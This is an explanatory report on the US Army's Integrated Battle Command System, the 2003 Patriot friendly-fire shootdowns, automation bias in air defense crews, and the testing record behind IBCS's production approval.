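# The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System and automation in air defense

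## How IBCS joins radars and launchers into one network

The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) is the US Army's command network for air and missile defense. It combines data from many radars into one picture of the sky and lets soldiers use that picture to fire any connected launcher. Its full name is the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System. The defense company Northrop Grumman develops it, and the Pentagon cleared it for full-rate production in April 2023. By July 2026, Poland was operating it and US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific also had it, according to *Tested and Trusted*, a company release on WebWire.

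The Army wanted IBCS to replace a collection of command systems that did not work together. The clearest example is Patriot, its main air and missile defense system since the 1980s. A Patriot battery has one radar, one manned control station and up to eight launchers. The U.S. Army's 1987 field manual on Patriot described the single radar as a strength because it did work that required nine radars in other systems. But the battery could engage only targets that its radar could detect. It could not engage a target that approached from behind a hill or from a direction the antenna did not face, and if it lost the radar, it could not fight at all.

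In a November 2015 test, networking allowed a Patriot interceptor to destroy a drone that the Patriot radar could not see (Iriarte, 2015). The Army flew the drone toward a defended site at low altitude, out of the Patriot radar's view but within view of two Sentinel air surveillance radars. IBCS calculated the shot from the Sentinel data, and the interceptor hit the drone, according to Shephard's *IAMD Battle Command System in new test*.

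More radars should also make some mistakes rarer. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft after the system misidentified them. But combining radars also puts more software between the radar signal and the soldier judging it, so it matters whether a person or software carries out each step.

### From first echo to intercept

An engagement follows the same steps with or without a network. A radar detects an object when the radar's pulse echoes back from it. The radar measures the object's distance from the echo's delay and its bearing from the direction of the beam. Software then combines successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion.

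The next steps are to classify and identify the track. Classification determines what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, based mainly on its speed, height and the shape of its path. Identification determines whether the object is friendly, hostile or unknown. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists Patriot's inputs to identification as the track's location and speed, its electronic emissions, and IFF.

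In identification friend or foe (IFF), the air defense unit sends a coded radio question, and a friendly aircraft's equipment should send back the right coded answer. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warned sailors that the equipment might well be "functioning improperly". According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a Patriot crew can look up an unknown track's flight history or ask other sources, such as AWACS radar aircraft, if those sources are working.

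Then a person or a machine applies the rules of engagement and decides whether to fire. The interceptor flies toward the target's predicted position, and radio updates correct its course. Near the end, Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor switches to its own seeker and destroys the target by hitting it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defense crews and their machines.

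### Who gives the order to fire

Patriot has two settings for firing. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a shot and fires only if a person authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. A separate setting controls whether identification is manual or automatic. With automatic identification and semi-automatic firing, a soldier approves every shot, but at targets that software has labeled "hostile".

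*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, it carries out the suggestion unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes closely match these two steps. The one-step difference is large because, if the crew does nothing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode.

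Patriot has an automatic mode because crews have little time to act. According to the MIT slides, the whole flight of an Iraqi Al Hussein missile lasts six to seven minutes and that of an Al Samoud three to four, and a crew has only part of that to work with. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles require more automation than semi-automatic mode provides, but he objects to the origin of the automatic logic. One of the contractor's engineers told him that they had adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in a more cluttered sky where mistakes about tracks are more likely, and Hawley found that its automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

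In both modes, the soldier does what engineers call supervisory control, which means watching an automated system and stepping in when it errs. Hawley and colleagues stress that this is very different from operating a weapon by hand, because the supervisor works with the radar and missiles only through a computer. They cite vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

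Automation bias, the best-known failure in this kind of work, is unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports or recommends. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice. An air defense crew makes an error of omission if it overlooks an incoming missile because the system raised no alert. It makes an error of commission if it approves a recommended shot at a friendly aircraft despite having evidence that the system has misidentified it.

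### The parts of the network

*Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, a report by the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has the plainest list of IBCS's parts. The report is named after the acquisition program that buys IBCS.

Soldiers watch the air picture, direct the radars and order shots from workstations in a shelter called an engagement operations center. Pierce (2025), in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, calls the center the system's primary component for data processing and communication. Batteries and the battalion above them all have these centers.

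The integrated fire control network connects the centers to the radars and launchers. Unlike an ordinary military data link, it has to carry data precise and timely enough to steer an interceptor. A track that is good enough to warn a commander of an approaching threat may be far too coarse or too late for that. Mobile relays extend the network's reach, and if one drops out, the network sends the data another way.

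Older equipment cannot connect directly to the IBCS network. Patriot and Sentinel components need hardware interface kits, which link them to the network through either an engagement operations center or a relay. The kits let the Army connect a radar or launcher without the rest of its battery.

Breaking Defense's *IBCS* (2020) describes an Army test at White Sands, New Mexico, in August 2020. The Army spread two Patriot radars, two Sentinels, three Patriot launchers and three engagement operations centers over 50 km of desert and connected them with seven relays. When testers jammed one relay, the network worked around it, and soldiers shot down both drones standing in for cruise missiles.

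### Two radars, one track

Suppose one of those drones comes over the horizon. A Sentinel radar well forward of the launchers detects it first and starts a track. A little later, a second radar starts its own track from another direction. DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)* describes the Sentinel as a radar that detects, tracks, identifies and classifies objects before sending track data to IBCS. Once the network has both tracks, software has to convert them to the same coordinates and time reference, determine whether they belong to one object, and if so merge them into a composite track.

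The algorithms IBCS uses to combine sensor data are not public. In *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, Williams (2026), the Army program office's technical director, writes of "compositing" the data into a single air picture but does not explain how this is done. The general method is standard, and a small example shows why it works. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real radar.

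In a simple example, an aircraft is 100 km from each of two radars, with Radar A due west of it and Radar B due south. Each radar's error has a standard deviation of 50 m in range and 200 m across its line of sight. Radars generally measure distance better than angle, and at 100 km an angular error of just over a tenth of a degree comes to 200 m. Radar A therefore locates the aircraft more accurately east–west than north–south, and Radar B does the reverse.

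Inverse-variance weighting averages the two reports and gives each a weight of one over its squared error. East–west, Radar A's report counts 16 times as much as Radar B's. The error of the average is

√(1 / (1/50² + 1/200²)) ≈ 48.5 m

and the north–south sum is the same with the radars swapped. The composite track is good to about 48.5 m on both axes. That hardly improves on the 50 m that each radar managed in its good direction. The gain is that the 200 m error has gone. Two radars standing side by side would do much worse, with about 35 m in range but still 141 m across, so much of the benefit comes from looking at the target from different angles.

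This assumes that the two tracks belong to the same aircraft. One common test compares the gap between the tracks with the gap that measurement error alone would produce. In this example the errors combine to about 206 m on each axis, so two reports of one aircraft will lie within about 626 m of each other 99 times in 100. A designer might therefore merge tracks less than 626 m apart and keep the rest separate. Real trackers also compare speed, heading and history, which helps a great deal, but they can still merge two aircraft into one track or show one aircraft as two.

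The first is a duplicate track. If the crew of Radar B sets its north reference half a degree off, its tracks shift by about 870 m at 100 km, well past the limit, and one aircraft appears on the screen as two. A crew could waste an interceptor on the copy. Worse, it could fire on a friendly aircraft, because if the aircraft's IFF reply attaches to only one of the tracks, the other looks like an unknown.

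The software can also make the opposite error and merge two aircraft into one track. If two aircraft are 400 m apart, one to the northeast of the other, and terrain hides a different one from each radar, Radar A may track only the southwestern aircraft and Radar B only the northeastern one. The tracks are close enough to pass the test, so the software will usually merge them. The composite track takes its east–west position almost entirely from one aircraft and its north–south position almost entirely from the other, which puts it about 267 m from both. The calculated error is still 48.5 m, because the formula uses only the radars' expected accuracy and doesn't check whether their reports belong together. If one of the aircraft answered the IFF interrogation, a single label now covers both a friendly aircraft and an unidentified one.

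A soldier who sees a single symbol would have little reason to doubt it, unless the display could also show the separate radar tracks combined to produce it. Williams mentions a common interface for soldiers at every level of command but does not say whether it can show those tracks. He also does not explain what IBCS does when two radars classify the same object differently, which may matter more to the soldier than a few meters of accuracy.

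Some evidence suggests that the matching works in a hard case. In the August 2020 test, the two drones flew in formation through a mountain range. Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army Intercepts Multiple Targets using Northrop Grumman Integrated Battle Command System*, a contractor's account, reports a single accurate composite track for each. This was one flight with two targets, and the Army has not published how often IBCS duplicates or wrongly merges tracks in a crowded sky.

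### From composite track to shot

Once the software has a composite track, it works out which weapons could reach the target and recommends one. Williams calls the principle "any sensor, best weapon", and part of the aim is to save the most advanced interceptors for the targets that need them. Such advice predates Patriot. Hawley and colleagues describe a command system called Missile Minder that recommended which unit should take which threat. IBCS can base its recommendations on data from radars outside the firing unit.

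Sharing radar data saved missiles in the August 2020 test. Army doctrine called for firing two Patriot interceptors at each target in case one missed. Army officials told Breaking Defense that the forward Sentinel radars detected the drones early, which gave the commander enough time and data to fire only one at each.

In the contractor's account, at the end of this chain IBCS computed the engagement solutions and presented them to soldiers, who then launched the interceptors. Software had done the detecting, tracking, matching and merging and had picked the launcher, while people had placed the radars and authorized the shots. It is less clear whether IBCS can also fire without that authorization, as Patriot can in automatic mode. Williams writes of targeting data flowing to weapons for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision", but he does not say which weapons may use each method,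 or under whose orders.

The need to guide interceptors in flight limits the "any sensor" approach in practice. An interceptor needs a radio link for course updates, and the Patriot radar normally provides it for the PAC-3. A battery with an excellent track from a Sentinel might therefore still need a Patriot radar to send updates to its missile. Shephard's *New data link ties Patriot missile into Integrated Battle Command System* reports a test in which a separate transmitter, Lockheed Martin's RIG-360 prototype, kept contact with a PAC-3 in flight. Northrop Grumman said the test removed the dependence on the Patriot radar. Units without such a transmitter presumably still need a Patriot radar, although another one on the network might provide the link.

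### What the network connects

The core of IBCS is still Sentinel radars, Patriot radars and Patriot launchers. Other systems are at very different stages.

| System | What it is | Place in IBCS |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Air-surveillance radar | Connected |
| Patriot | Radar and launchers | Connected |
| LTAMDS | New radar with 360-degree coverage | Being added; full-rate production decision planned for mid-to-late 2028 |
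| IFPC | Launcher for use against cruise missiles and drones | Being added; full-rate production decision planned for early 2027 |
| THAAD | High-altitude defense against ballistic missiles | A priority for integration as of February 2024 |
| G/ATOR and F-35 | Marine Corps radar; fighter aircraft | Share data only |

The Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS) will replace the Patriot radar and, unlike it, cover all directions. It has worked with IBCS in live firings, most recently in April 2026. In its latest assessment, *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, the test office, DOT&E, found the radar "not currently suitable" because it broke down too often and took too long to set up and move. The Army still plans to send two specially configured prototypes to Guam in fiscal 2027.

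The Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC) has depended on IBCS from the start and has no older command system to fall back on. Its platoon has four launchers, a Sentinel radar, an engagement operations center and at least one relay. The link between launcher and center is critical, and the test office recorded frequent communications faults on it during a 2024 demonstration. The Army sent prototypes to South Korea in fiscal 2025, and IFPC took part in a live firing with IBCS and the newer Sentinel A4 in April 2026.

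THAAD, short for Terminal High Altitude Area Defense, is further from joining the network. In *Integrating Sensory Precision with Fire Control*, Whetston lists THAAD's command post among those that IBCS should eventually replace. In *US Army to test missile defense command system with THAAD weapon*, Judson (2024) reported a more modest step, an experiment in passing data from IBCS to THAAD's existing command system to find out how much that system could handle.

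The other services contribute data but keep control of their own weapons. CSIS's *In IBCS Test, Patriot, F-35s Intercept Cruise Missile Target* describes a July 2021 test in which two Air Force F-35s and a Marine Corps G/ATOR radar fed tracks into the network alongside the Army's radars. The Marine radar's data reached IBCS through a software bridge from the Navy's track-sharing network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability. An Army crew can therefore fire a Patriot interceptor at a target that a Marine radar or fighter jet is tracking, but it cannot use IBCS to fire a missile from a Navy ship.

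## How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against these aircraft. So 18% of the engagements were fratricide, the military term for killing one's own or allied forces.

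The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. In the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft, the battery that hit the Tornado had almost no data from other units, while the units involved in the F/A-18 shootdown shared data and confirmed one another's mistake.

### The Tornado

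The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected it. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired, and the interceptor hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet.

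The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types that exist worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

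Accounts differ on how long the crew could have waited before firing. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, and Hawley less than ten seconds. Neither says when that period begins. In Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, the lieutenant in charge radios other Patriot units to ask whether they can see the missile, and none can. That exchange would be hard to fit into ten seconds, so a minute seems more likely for the whole decision.

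IFF failed both on the Tornado and at the Patriot battery. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The Tornado passed a Mode 4 check on the ground, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure. Some power failures did not trigger the cockpit warning, so the crew would not have known. At the battery, the Mode 4 equipment worked but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's IFF entirely.

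*Army of None* leaves open the possibility that the airmen switched off their IFF over Iraq and forgot to turn it back on, but the inquiry rejected this explanation. The book also claims that the battery could not have read a reply even if the aircraft's IFF had been working. This appears to be wrong, because the inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no data link and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The investigators thought a wider picture of the sky would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

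The published findings do not name the battery's firing mode, but a person almost certainly ordered the shot. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. In *Army of None*, the lieutenant weighs the evidence and decides to fire, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes soldiers acting on the computer's recommendation. These accounts fit semi-automatic mode. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT course slides, mentions a belief that the shootdowns happened in automatic mode but gives no evidence for it. The word "autonomous" may have added to the confusion. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but the inquiry used the term to mean that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters, whether or not a person controlled the firing.

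US Central Command found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and disciplined no one. The lieutenant, who was 22 and had just finished training, stayed at her post. By the end of the war, her battery had made 45% of the successful ballistic missile engagements, according to *Army of None*.

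### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, another Patriot battery locked its radar on a US F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which knocked out the radar but hurt no one.

By then the Army was adding safeguards. It ordered units to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on standby, so that the units could track targets but not fire. But units could still use automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The only human step left before firing at a supposed ballistic missile was therefore to return a launcher from standby to ready, which did not look like a decision to fire.

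On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back from central Iraq to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his main concerns.

Hawley's 2017 account begins with electromagnetic interference, which made the system report a ballistic missile where there was none. *Army of None* suggests that the interference came from another Patriot radar, because units were strung out along the road to Baghdad instead of spread over an area. At the battalion's command post, the tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

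Two PAC-3 interceptors flew toward the supposed missile, switched on their seekers and found White's jet instead. His IFF was working, according to *Army of None*, and Patriot's radar showed him as an aircraft. Neither protected him, because the system was shooting at a different track.

Central Command instead found that a battery had mistaken the jet itself for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The battery notified the command post, which made the same mistake, and then a second battery did too. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley also wrote of a misclassified aircraft in 2007, but described a false track in 2017.

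The dispute may never be settled. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station, reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. Riggs had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed sources for what followed. They told him that the display placed the missile's launch point in Iraq and its impact point on the battery's own position, and showed several batteries tracking it.

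In either version of events, agreement between units made a mistake more convincing. Agreement is strong evidence only if the units' errors are independent. If two radars each independently report a false missile once in 100 cases, both will be wrong together once in 10,000. If the same fault causes both radars' errors, both will be wrong together once in 100, so the second report adds no evidence.

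The sources also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Central Command, perhaps overruling the board, said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, according to the Defense Science Board, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights for each missile, even a very small error rate can make a large share of alarms false.

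Suppose that the software detects all nine missiles and mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. The second figure is an assumption, not a measured rate. The expected number of false alarms is

41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1

and their share of all alarms is

4.1 / (9 + 4.1) ≈ 31%

Nearly a third of the alarms would be false even if the software handled 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly. At one error per 1,000 friendly sorties, 82% of the alarms would be false. Keeping the share below 1% would require the software to misclassify no more than about one friendly sortie in 450,000.

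The problem was probably worse, because several batteries could observe the same aircraft. The Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, and Riggs wrote of hundreds of false missile tracks. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), so every alarm for one was false.

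A crew that knew a third of its alarms were false should still fire at an apparent ballistic missile if it had no way to check. Bertuccelli points out that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken launch would kill fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and 10, firing minimizes expected deaths whenever the chance that the missile is real exceeds about 1%.

The case for firing at the Tornado was weaker. A real anti-radiation missile would have threatened mainly the radar and the people near it, and the one that hit a Patriot radar the next day injured nobody. But losing the radar would have left the troops it protected exposed to ballistic missiles.

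### Why the errors got through

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air defense systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but this war had more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

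Poor IFF and isolation explain much of the Tornado shootdown but little of the F/A-18 shootdown, because the F/A-18's IFF was working and its attackers were in contact with one another. Better connections would not have been enough to save White, since the connected units agreed on the wrong identification.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted an explanation of how the Army had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than another reconstruction of the events. For what became the Patriot Vigilance project, Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

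Hawley's explanation starts with what he calls undisciplined automation, in which designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators without establishing whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the faults and trainers did not teach crews about them. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, without ever testing this. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

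Other evidence supports the claim that the faults were known. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in another exercise in April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Before the invasion, Riggs watched a contractor burst into a command post in Kuwait, shouting at soldiers not to shoot. They told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report he cites found that a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but nobody had warned the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

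Hawley worked on early studies that found Patriot's automatic mode too brittle for use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army came out of the war confident. It then reduced both crew experience and training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this reliance on automation, and a specialist on the 2003 investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything. The warning makes his account more credible than one formed only after the event, although he could not predict when this kind of accident would happen.

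*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis, examines the Tornado shootdown with a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The method treats safety as a control problem. At each level, from the battery and aircraft up to the combined headquarters, the analyst asks which safeguards should have prevented the accident and why they did not.

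People far from the Patriot crew were also involved. Air planners set a landing approach that did not account for the Patriot batteries. No one is known to have noticed that the Tornado was not answering IFF queries. The battalion knowingly let the battery operate without a data link because troops at Camp Doha needed protection. McCarthy argues that the battalion could still have sent narrower classification criteria by voice for the crew to enter by hand, but it did not. His remedies include safe corridors for returning aircraft and IFF checks during flight.

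McCarthy relies on the published British and Defense Science Board summaries, so his thesis adds little new evidence. But it shows how many chances there were to prevent the shootdown before the lieutenant had to decide anything. Hawley explains more persuasively why the lieutenant had so little reason to doubt the display.

### How much automation bias explains

Vane complained of "absolute trust in automation", and Hawley concluded that the crews had shown automation bias. *Army of None* agrees that the crews did not question the machine when they should have. But in the book's account, the lieutenant did question it by asking other units and checking the information she had. She found nothing to suggest a friendly aircraft, and she did not know that Patriot could make this kind of mistake. Training had also taught crews to engage early, which discouraged them from waiting to see whether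 the track changed, the most useful check available.

In the F/A-18 case, the operators could have called up data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs's sources said the interceptors launched before anyone could look. The tactical director believed the false report, so automation bias may have played a part. But his order was fatal because he misunderstood what the system would do next, which is a different error from automation bias.

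About 100 miles to the south, the display at Alpha Battery, in the same battalion, reclassified the second F/A-18 from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and did not fire. The next day, the display at the battery that had shot down White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its commanders did not trust the system and held fire.

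If these accounts are right, the crews were capable of doubting the machine. Alpha was farther from the apparent threat and had more time. Fifteen simultaneous missiles were also less believable than one, and by then the crew may have heard about the missing jet. Automation bias fairly describes what the Army had taught its operators, but it doesn't explain what each crew did as well. Telling them to be more skeptical would have helped little unless they also had time to check and knew which mistakes to look for.

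### What changed afterward

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested. Similar limits were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

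The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning that would work in all failure modes. The US Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley considered this an important change, but training did not become much longer and soldiers still moved on before they had mastered the job.

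The Army also developed new software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq. With it, the Army introduced the Fire Coordination Center, a larger team at the battalion command post that could take over firing decisions from the crew in a battery's control van. This was meant to give the people making those decisions a better view of the whole situation, though they would still have to decide quickly enough to stop a ballistic missile.

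The Army tested both in 2006, with poor results. Crews had completed their training without reaching the required performance. Hawley reported that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. Software dropped tracks or matched them incorrectly, and units lost their network connections. Because the crews were badly prepared, the test could not show clearly how much the new software or command arrangement had helped. But the Army Evaluation Center concluded that operating PDB-6 required more than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the software barely addressed these problems.

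Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents were still occurring in tests of later Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not trained for.

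## How IBCS was tested and approved for production

IBCS did so badly in its first large test with soldiers, in 2016, that the decision to start producing it slipped by four years. The Pentagon approved full-rate production, meaning purchase in quantity, in April 2023. Much of the evidence behind that approval is secret, so outsiders have to judge the decision from test summaries, audits and announcements.

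### Who was responsible for what

Army Futures Command, which the Army created in 2018, worked out what new equipment soldiers needed. Its air and missile defense cross-functional team, which brought together requirements writers, buyers and users, took the lead on air defense. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports in *Army Modernization* (2025) that another Army directorate wrote the IBCS requirements in 2010 and that the team helped update them in 2020.

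The Integrated Fires Mission Command Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, manages IBCS development and buys the system. Northrop Grumman is the prime contractor. The Army Test and Evaluation Command runs the operational tests, in which soldiers use the equipment under conditions meant to resemble combat. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, approves the test plans and independently judges whether the system does its job, whether soldiers can use and maintain it, and whether it can withstand attack, including cyberattack.

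DOT&E has only an advisory role, so the production decision went to the Defense Acquisition Board, a senior Pentagon review body. William LaPlante, then the under secretary of defense for acquisition, had final authority. The project manager, Colonel Chris Hill, said IBCS was the only Army program in its category for which LaPlante held that authority, according to *Army integrated air and missile defense system achieves full rate production* (Pierce, 2023).

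The Army has since reorganized both the offices that buy its systems and those that write the requirements. *A New Chapter in Army Acquisition* (Kienzle, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the Army began merging the project office's parent, Program Executive Office Missiles and Space, with a rapid prototyping office. The merged organization is called Portfolio Acquisition Executive Fires. The IBCS project office survived the merger and, according to Williams, was under the new organization in February 2026.

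Futures Command became part of a new Transformation and Training Command in 2025. It is unclear whether the air defense team still exists as a unit. The former director of a sister team for sensors now works at the new command, according to the Space & Missile Defense Symposium's biography *Mr. Michael C. Monteleone*. That suggests the new command took on some of the teams' people, but not necessarily the teams themselves.

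### The 2016 test

A limited user test lets soldiers try a system before the Army commits to producing it. The Army held one for IBCS from March through May 2016 at White Sands, New Mexico, and Fort Bliss, Texas. Soldiers ran the system continuously for three 72-hour periods. The Army also conducted two missile flight tests and held sessions in which soldiers used real equipment against simulated attacks.

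The Army went ahead with the test although DOT&E considered the system immature. On 3 February, before the test began, IBCS had 32 open reports of software problems in the two most serious classes and was averaging 6 to 8 hours between system aborts. The Army's own threshold for starting the test was 31 hours.

In the test itself, IBCS showed a 6% chance of running for 72 hours without a system abort. The requirement was 90%. If aborts occur at a constant average rate, the chance of getting through 72 hours is

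P = e^(−72/m)

where m is the mean number of hours between aborts. Solving for m gives

m = −72 / ln P

so 6% implies a mean of about 26 hours and 90% a mean of about 683. The same formula converts the earlier figures into chances of finishing a 72-hour run.

| | Mean hours between aborts | Chance of 72 hours without an abort |
|---|---|---|
| IBCS in February 2016 | 6–8 | About 1 in 8,000 at best |
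| Threshold for starting the test | 31 | 10% |
| IBCS during the test | About 26 (calculated) | 6% |
| Requirement | About 683 (calculated) | 90% |

IBCS had improved considerably since February, but it still needed to run about 27 times longer between aborts. The threshold for starting the test was very low, since a system that just met it would fail nine 72-hour runs out of ten. That figure assumes a constant failure rate, which is a simplification because software often fails in clusters, for example under heavy load.

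Three runs are enough to reveal a system this unreliable, but completing all three would not have shown that it was reliable. A system with only a 60% chance of finishing each run would still complete all three about one time in five.

The engagement operations centers averaged up to 16 hours between failures that made them ineffective, against a requirement of 446 hours. That average is shorter than the 26 hours implied for the whole system, perhaps because one center could keep working when another failed, or because DOT&E counted the two kinds of failure differently.

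For soldiers, this meant workstations that lagged and froze during missions. The median repair took about 13 minutes, roughly twice as long as the flight of an Iraqi Al Hussein missile. Relays also failed, and each failure cut the crew off from a radar or launcher.

The air picture was poor as well. During most of the continuous running, workstations showed several false tracks when only one test aircraft was in the air, and operators often struggled to find the real target. IBCS also had not yet solved the data-sharing problem of 2003. It could not work effectively on Link 16, the data link that US and allied forces use to share tracks, and it had trouble with duplicate tracks there.

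In surveys, 40% of operators complained of poor training. Immature software also kept soldiers from coordinating properly with the people who had authority to identify targets and order engagements. DOT&E could therefore assess operators only on basic air defense missions, so the test gave little information about how they would handle an ambiguous target.

IBCS had looked much better in live firings. In May and November 2015, it defeated its targets in two flight tests, including a drone that the Patriot radar could not detect. But Northrop Grumman contractors, not soldiers, operated it. Within three months of the second success, the system was averaging less than eight hours between aborts. An intercept can show that the chain from radar to missile works once with experts at the controls, even if the system is still unfit for a three-day deployment.

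New software that the Army tested in July 2016 also had numerous faults. Milestone C, the decision to begin initial production, was planned for November but went on hold in August. The Pentagon's inspector general also recommended postponing it, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Should Postpone IAMD Initial Production Decision Until Testing Completes*.

### The retest and the two-part trial

The Army repeated the limited user test at White Sands from July to September 2020, the period that included the August firing against two drones. Based on a preliminary analysis, DOT&E reported better software stability and hardware reliability than in 2016, but it gave no public figure to compare with the 6%. Pandemic travel restrictions prevented its staff from observing the test.

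Two problems remained. The simulators standing in for Patriot radars and launchers had faults that made it harder to assess how well IBCS worked, and in some events the air picture differed between operations centers. DOT&E did not describe the differences, but any inconsistency undermines the purpose of a shared picture, because two crews discussing a suspicious track by radio need to know they are looking at the same thing.

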